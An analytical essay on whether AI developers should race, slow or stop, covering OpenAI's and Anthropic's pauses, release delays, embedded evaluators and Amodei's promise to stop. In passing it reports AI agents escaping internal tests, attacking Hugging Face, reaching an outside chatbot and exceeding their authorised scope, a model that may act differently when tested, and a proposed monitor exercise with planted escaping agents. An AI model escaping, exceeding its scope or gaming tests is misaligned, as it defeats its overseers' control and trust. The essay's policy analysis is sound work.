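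For a democracy to hold an AI company to account, the public must be able to restrain the government, and the government must be able to restrain the company. Americans can restrain their government, but it has only some of the power it needs over AI companies, so living in a democracy doesn't by itself make OpenAI or Anthropic accountable. In China, the state can restrain companies, but the public can't restrain the state. That arrangement might even be better for preventing a loss of control, which doesn't depend on anyone's political aims, if China's leaders took the danger seriously. It is clearly worse for preventing the abuse of a system that works, because a company that wins in America may still have to contend with elections and judges, while a ruling party that wins in China would face neither.

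The real dispute is over how much worse it would be if China won the race. Some people expect AI to make repression permanent, while others doubt that China would gain decisive power over anyone outside its borders. Both sides often treat E as small and fixed. The table shows how many percentage points racing could add to the racer's own risk of catastrophe, starting from 10%, before holding back became the better choice. The other figures come from the illustrative example.

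| Harm from the rival's power (D) | E = 0.05 | E = 0.15 | E = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0 | Racing is already worse |
| 0.3 | 13.7 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 27 | 25 | 21 |

Someone who sets D at 0.6 has little reason to care about American checks and balances, because the case for racing holds at almost any value of E. For everyone else, they matter a great deal. At D = 0.3, if an unchecked American winner abused its power as badly as a Chinese one, the racer would have almost no margin for carelessness. Binding laws that lowered E from 0.15 to 0.05 would restore nearly four points of that margin. A developer that believes its own case for racing therefore has a selfish reason to want a regulator that can find out what it is doing and stop it.

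## Stopping, slowing and repairing after a lapse

A developer whose own safety lapses defeat its case for racing can stop, but it can also slow down alone, slow down together with its competitors, or keep its speed while it repairs the fault.

The illustrative example roughly compares some of these options for a country. Suppose lapses have raised its chance of catastrophe at full speed from 10% to 20%. Slowing down would cut this to 15%, but would also cut the country's chance of being first from 80% to 75%.

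| Option | Chance that the racer is first | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 0.20 | 0.273 |
| Slowing down | 75% | 0.15 | 0.246 |
| Holding back | 40% | 0.10 | 0.301 |
| Stopping for good | 0% | None | 0.405 |

Slowing down does best here, and it would still beat full speed if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by only a little over one percentage point. So small a reduction is enough because slowing down lets the rival come first in only five more cases in a hundred, and it lowers the risk in the seventy-five where the racer still comes first. Stopping for good does worst because the rival is then certain to come first, unless it stops too.

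Repairing a fault without slowing development makes sense when the developer knows the cause and the repair is quick. Google and xAI, for example, could publish their safety documents on launch day without delaying other work. Continuing at full speed makes much less sense when nobody understands the fault, because each new model may have the same fault and more power. Amodei, for example, fears a stronger swarm that is as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

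The repair also depends on what the lapse damaged. A company that has become more dangerous has to reduce the danger. If the lapse only weakened outsiders' grounds for trusting the company, it may be as safe as before, but it has to give them new evidence, which can take longer than fixing the original fault.

### Whether only the careful would stop

The main objection to a rule that developers must stop after a lapse is that only scrupulous ones would obey it, while careless ones would carry on and win. Anthropic relied on this argument when it deleted its promise to pause.

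Suppose that three American companies are equally likely to be first, and that their chances of losing control are 10%, 15% and 25%. If the middle one stops after a lapse, the average chance that the winner loses control rises from 16.7% to 17.5%. The objection is therefore right that stopping raises the danger, but the effect is small because the company that left was about average. If the safest company left, the average would rise to 20%. The objection is strongest for a company that is more careful than its competitors, and a serious lapse casts doubt on whether the company is.

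The objection also assumes that only the winner's system matters. If each company's system could escape separately, the chance that at least one does is about 43% with three companies and 33% with two. One company's stopping would then make the world safer however careless the others were. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

The objection is much weaker for a country with a secure lead. Its government can impose the same rules on careless and careful companies, so the careless ones don't take over the field. Only foreign developers are exempt, and a country that is well ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind them. According to Mathur, Amodei similarly says that safety standards have to be compulsory, because one developer's failure could endanger the public even if most of the others followed them.

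Some critics think a developer should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid doing so. He supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have defended SURA, while Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has argued against it.

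Häggström's principle is hard to dispute if stopping causes a real delay. If only one company among several stops, the delay might be very small, so raising awareness is the more important half of the proposal. Legislators would find it hard to ignore a leading company that gave up its main business because it thought the work too dangerous. But a company can do this only once, and nobody can predict how Washington or Beijing would respond.

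### What slowing costs against China

In December 2026, ChinaTalk published an estimate of how far the United States could slow down without losing its lead. It starts from a finding by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch measures from public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to estimate the true lead.

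China owes part of its position to American work. Its companies train on the outputs of American models, and they can often buy training data cheaply a few months after American companies paid high prices for it. They also get ideas through papers, gossip and theft. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months through distillation. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. It doubts that Chinese companies could close that gap with cleverer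 methods, because companies with more chips can run more experiments, and Chinese innovations help American companies too.

ChinaTalk then compares two ways of slowing. One limits the inputs to development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. Each step up in capability requires several times more computing power, so a large cut shortens the lead less than one might expect. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of lead, and those that gave up three quarters would lose about six and a half, nearly the whole lead. ChinaTalk expects input limits to use up a good part of the lead but not all of it.

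The other way is for companies to keep building but test each model for longer before releasing it. American capabilities would grow almost as fast as before, so the real lead would shrink little, if at all, and might widen. A six-month delay would set China back by six months if all its progress came from following American releases. If none of it did, China would lose nothing and would nearly catch up with the American models on sale, though not with the unreleased ones. ChinaTalk also argues that Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily gain the revenue American companies lost.

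These estimates are rough. The distillation figure rests on scarce evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model, and other estimates vary widely. American companies are also already blocking some distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, China would lose less from a release delay. ChinaTalk doubts this will last, because resellers offer Chinese customers access through foreign proxies, and because customers can still see what a model does on a programmer's computer even when the company hides the model's reasoning. The estimate also assumes that the gap in chips persists, but smuggling or looser export rules could narrow it.

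Release delays use up less of a country's lead than limits on computing power and automated research, but they mostly protect against misuse and do nothing about agents that escape from internal tests. The limits do more to reduce the risk of losing control. The table above suggests that a country could give up a fair amount of its lead and still be better off.

If the United States stopped completely and alone, China would have no new American advances to follow. On ChinaTalk's figures, it would still reach the present American level in roughly seven to 14 months and could then go further.

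How much that matters depends on what the lead is for. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay by the writer Gwern, asks supporters of racing what they would do with a year's advantage. They could sabotage Chinese projects, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy a year of fast growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that most of them have decided. Someone who wouldn't attack China has little use for a long lead except to spend the time on safety, and slowing down is one way to do that.

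### Slowing together

A company that slows alone loses customers and researchers to rivals that don't, so companies usually say they would rather slow together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival companies when he spoke to OpenAI staff in September, though agreement might be difficult.

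*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), from GovAI, describes how developers could pause together. They test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers are told and pause related work. They all resume only after analysing the danger, adding precautions and meeting safety thresholds. If the companies had applied such a scheme to escapes, OpenAI's competitors would have paused similar work in July, and none of them would have gained an advantage from the others' caution. But a developer that reports a dangerous model stops its own work as well as everyone else's, which gives it a motive not to test too hard, so outsiders would have to run the tests.

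Amodei notes that his September essay proposes some kinds of coordination that are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. In November he asked for a law instead. It would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, and let regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching safeguards.

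That proposal is much stricter than an earlier one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer, recounts that a draft bill Anthropic had been showing to congressional staff leaked in October. It would have let only the Commerce Department go to court to stop a model, and only when losses above a billion dollars, or deaths and serious injuries among more than 50 people, were imminent. Anthropic may have changed its mind in six weeks, partly under criticism. But Amodei's essay cites no bill text or sponsor for the waiting period, so it's too early to say which version the company will fight for.

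Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and they want companies to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model passes a threshold. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. As the company argues, shared standards would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of caution, but only if somebody can tell when a competitor has broken them.

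### OpenAI's pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI has paused training twice since the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days later.

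In September OpenAI went further and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. Altman and Brockman later said that stopping had hurt the company competitively, and that it had done so without knowing whether other companies kept comparable standards. If so, OpenAI slowed down alone, which many companies say is impossible.

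Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI slowed. The Associated Press reported in September that the company would end its pause when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to the company. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report from the start of December, said it was unclear whether the pause was still in force. A pause can't reassure outsiders much if it ends without their knowledge, even if the company used the time well.

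Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a newsletter commenting on the press reports, describes researchers finding risks in testing serious enough to stop the launch. This is the best sign so far that OpenAI's safety staff can now prevail over a release date, something two of their colleagues failed to do before the Hugging Face attack.

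A withheld release is also easier to verify than a delayed training run, because anyone can see that the model isn't on sale. But it is weaker evidence that the fault is gone. Even the later GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests is only limited evidence of this, since the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

Anthropic says no incident prompted its own delay, which moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Mathur reports that the company is using the time to protect its model weights, the files that store a trained model, and to improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.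 It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Anthropic reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says this is typical of what AI-assisted searches find across the industry. If he is right, the delay was useful, and competitors that haven't searched as hard still have most of their own vulnerabilities. The figure also means Anthropic had been trying to stay ahead of China while its own systems had thousands of weaknesses, though it hasn't said how many a thief could have used.

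The evidence for the delay comes almost entirely from Anthropic. Tech Trenches, a hostile critic, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the November date or will see the day training begins. But even Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something, because Anthropic had also described a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Investor protection law thus provided a check that no AI safety law requires.

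The delay was a modest setback. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the six-to-twelve-month lead that Amodei thinks American companies have. Some of that lead may be recovered, since Chinese companies will also wait longer to learn from the model. Anthropic released new versions of its main models on 9 November, so customers had something new to buy. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't measure investors' opinion of the delay, but it gives no sign that they thought the delay would be expensive.

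Anthropic's other new measure is a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Amodei thinks even a short wait keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and he may lengthen the wait.

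Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of models would bring AI past human control, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add roughly 12 to 18 months over the same six generations.

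Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and a procedure that works for two weeks could work for twelve weeks. But he evidently thinks the longer wait is safer, and his company won't adopt it alone. Anthropic therefore accepts the added danger of waiting 14 days instead of 60 because of competition, and such dangers weigh more heavily in the inequality. Nobody outside the company has yet committed to checking even the 14-day wait. For now, Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, a judgment someone has to make because many techniques that make a model more reliable also make it more useful.

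### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have promised to let embedded evaluators check what they do, and Anthropic's terms are better known. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

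SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing only one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

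Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's requirements for evaluators and says they shouldn't hold equity in the developer they examine. This rules out the most blatant conflict of interest, but the developer still picks its evaluators, and an evaluator that also makes money helping clients deploy AI has a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

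METR's November report on Anthropic shows some of what the arrangement can achieve. Anthropic defended its heavy redactions by saying the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed and to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the published case is incomplete, and roughly where, which they wouldn't learn from a company's own report. They still have to trust six people's reading of the evidence, and METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

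Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security consultant, who says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice. John Strand, who runs another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Krell would also rather have the six than nobody, and wants their number to grow as the models become more capable.

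Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully kept its commitment to employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to hide. Reuters reported that both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations. OpenAI has the harder task of persuading outsiders because it dismissed the researcher who was its main technical contact with METR.

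A government laboratory whose staff have security clearances might be able to examine a model's architecture, which METR can't see, without endangering the lead over China. But it would have to report its conclusions in a form the public could use.

### The promise to stop

In his November essay, Amodei makes a promise that goes further than any of these measures. He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is stricter than Anthropic's policy because it has no exception for what competitors do. But it is also far less specific, which matters more than its strictness.

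Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that safe AI is impossible, but almost no single event could show that. A model's escape would prove only that the company built this one badly, and the next attempt might go better. Amodei says he rejected the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and came to believe that people's choices can change the size of the risk. That view is reasonable, but someone who holds it will tend to treat each failure as a reason to choose better next time. Amodei may therefore never conclude that safe AI is impossible, even if the evidence comes to show it.

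A promise about the next model would be much more useful. Anthropic could say, for instance, that it won't train a stronger model while its current ones take severely harmful actions at more than a stated rate in a realistic test, or while its monitors miss more than a stated share of planted sabotage. The company could meet or fail these conditions within months, and outsiders could see whether it had met them.

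It is also unclear who "we" are. If the chief executive decides, the promise depends on the judgement of the person with the most to lose from stopping. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) suggests taking Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. Staff or directors could decide instead, but they hold shares or answer to people who do. Shaya Zarkesh, a former employee, has described how easily colleagues at Anthropic found reasons to continue.

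Suppose safe AI is out of reach, the company would recognise this half the time, and it would stop in half of those cases. Its promise to stop would then protect the public in one case out of four. A stated threshold makes the company more likely to recognise the problem, and an outside judge makes it harder for the company to change its mind afterwards.

Competition would be strongest when the promise came due. If Anthropic decided that nobody could build AI safely, OpenAI and the Chinese companies would probably disagree. Anthropic deleted its pledge to pause on the argument that one company's restraint leaves the least careful in charge, and that argument would apply in full. An executive who accepted it in February 2026 has to explain why he wouldn't accept it then.

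Anthropic says it will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It could publish its criteria for that decision beforehand, and METR could assess whether it met them.

### What a real repair requires

A repair has to give outsiders a reason to trust the developer again, and an announcement that any developer would make doesn't do that. Suppose that after a lapse the odds are three to one that a developer is the dangerous kind. If a careful developer would make a particular repair 60% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time, seeing the repair brings the odds to even. If both would make it, the odds stay at three to one. So the repair should require the developer to give up money, time or some of its lead, because a dangerous developer is less willing to do so.

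Outsiders should also check it, and they should be able to publish without permission and say what the company kept from them. It should stay in place when a rival advances, because a safeguard that the company drops as soon as a competitor releases a better model protects the public only when there is little pressure to drop it.

| Repair | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check | If a rival pulls ahead |
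|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | High, by its own account | Neither its extent nor its end | It paused without waiting for others, but chooses when to resume |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | A finished model's revenue | That the model isn't on sale | Unknown |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | A statement in its prospectus | Unknown, as Anthropic sets the end date |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks per frontier model | Nothing so far | A longer wait depends on a law |
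| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Staff time and some risk to secrets | METR's reports, with redactions | Anthropic committed to it alone |

None of these clearly passes all three tests, though the evaluators come closest. The evaluators can't repair anything themselves, so their main value is to make other repairs believable.

In an adequate repair of OpenAI's failure to monitor its internal tests, METR might hide agents with instructions to escape among ordinary test runs, without telling the staff on duty. It would publish how many the monitors caught and how long it took to shut each one down. OpenAI would not train a more capable model until the monitors had caught 300 in a row, which would put the miss rate below about 1%, and it would announce in advance that a release by Google or DeepSeek wouldn't change this. The exercise would take some months, and it wouldn't show whether a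 model that recognised the test would behave differently at other times.

If China were about to gain decisive power, the lesser-evil justification could apply again, and defenders of racing may be right that no government would let its companies keep such a promise. But a rival's new model seldom creates that kind of emergency, since ChinaTalk estimates that China is six months or more behind. A racer that wants to be released from its promise should have to convince someone else that the danger is imminent, and a competitor's launch date should not be enough evidence.
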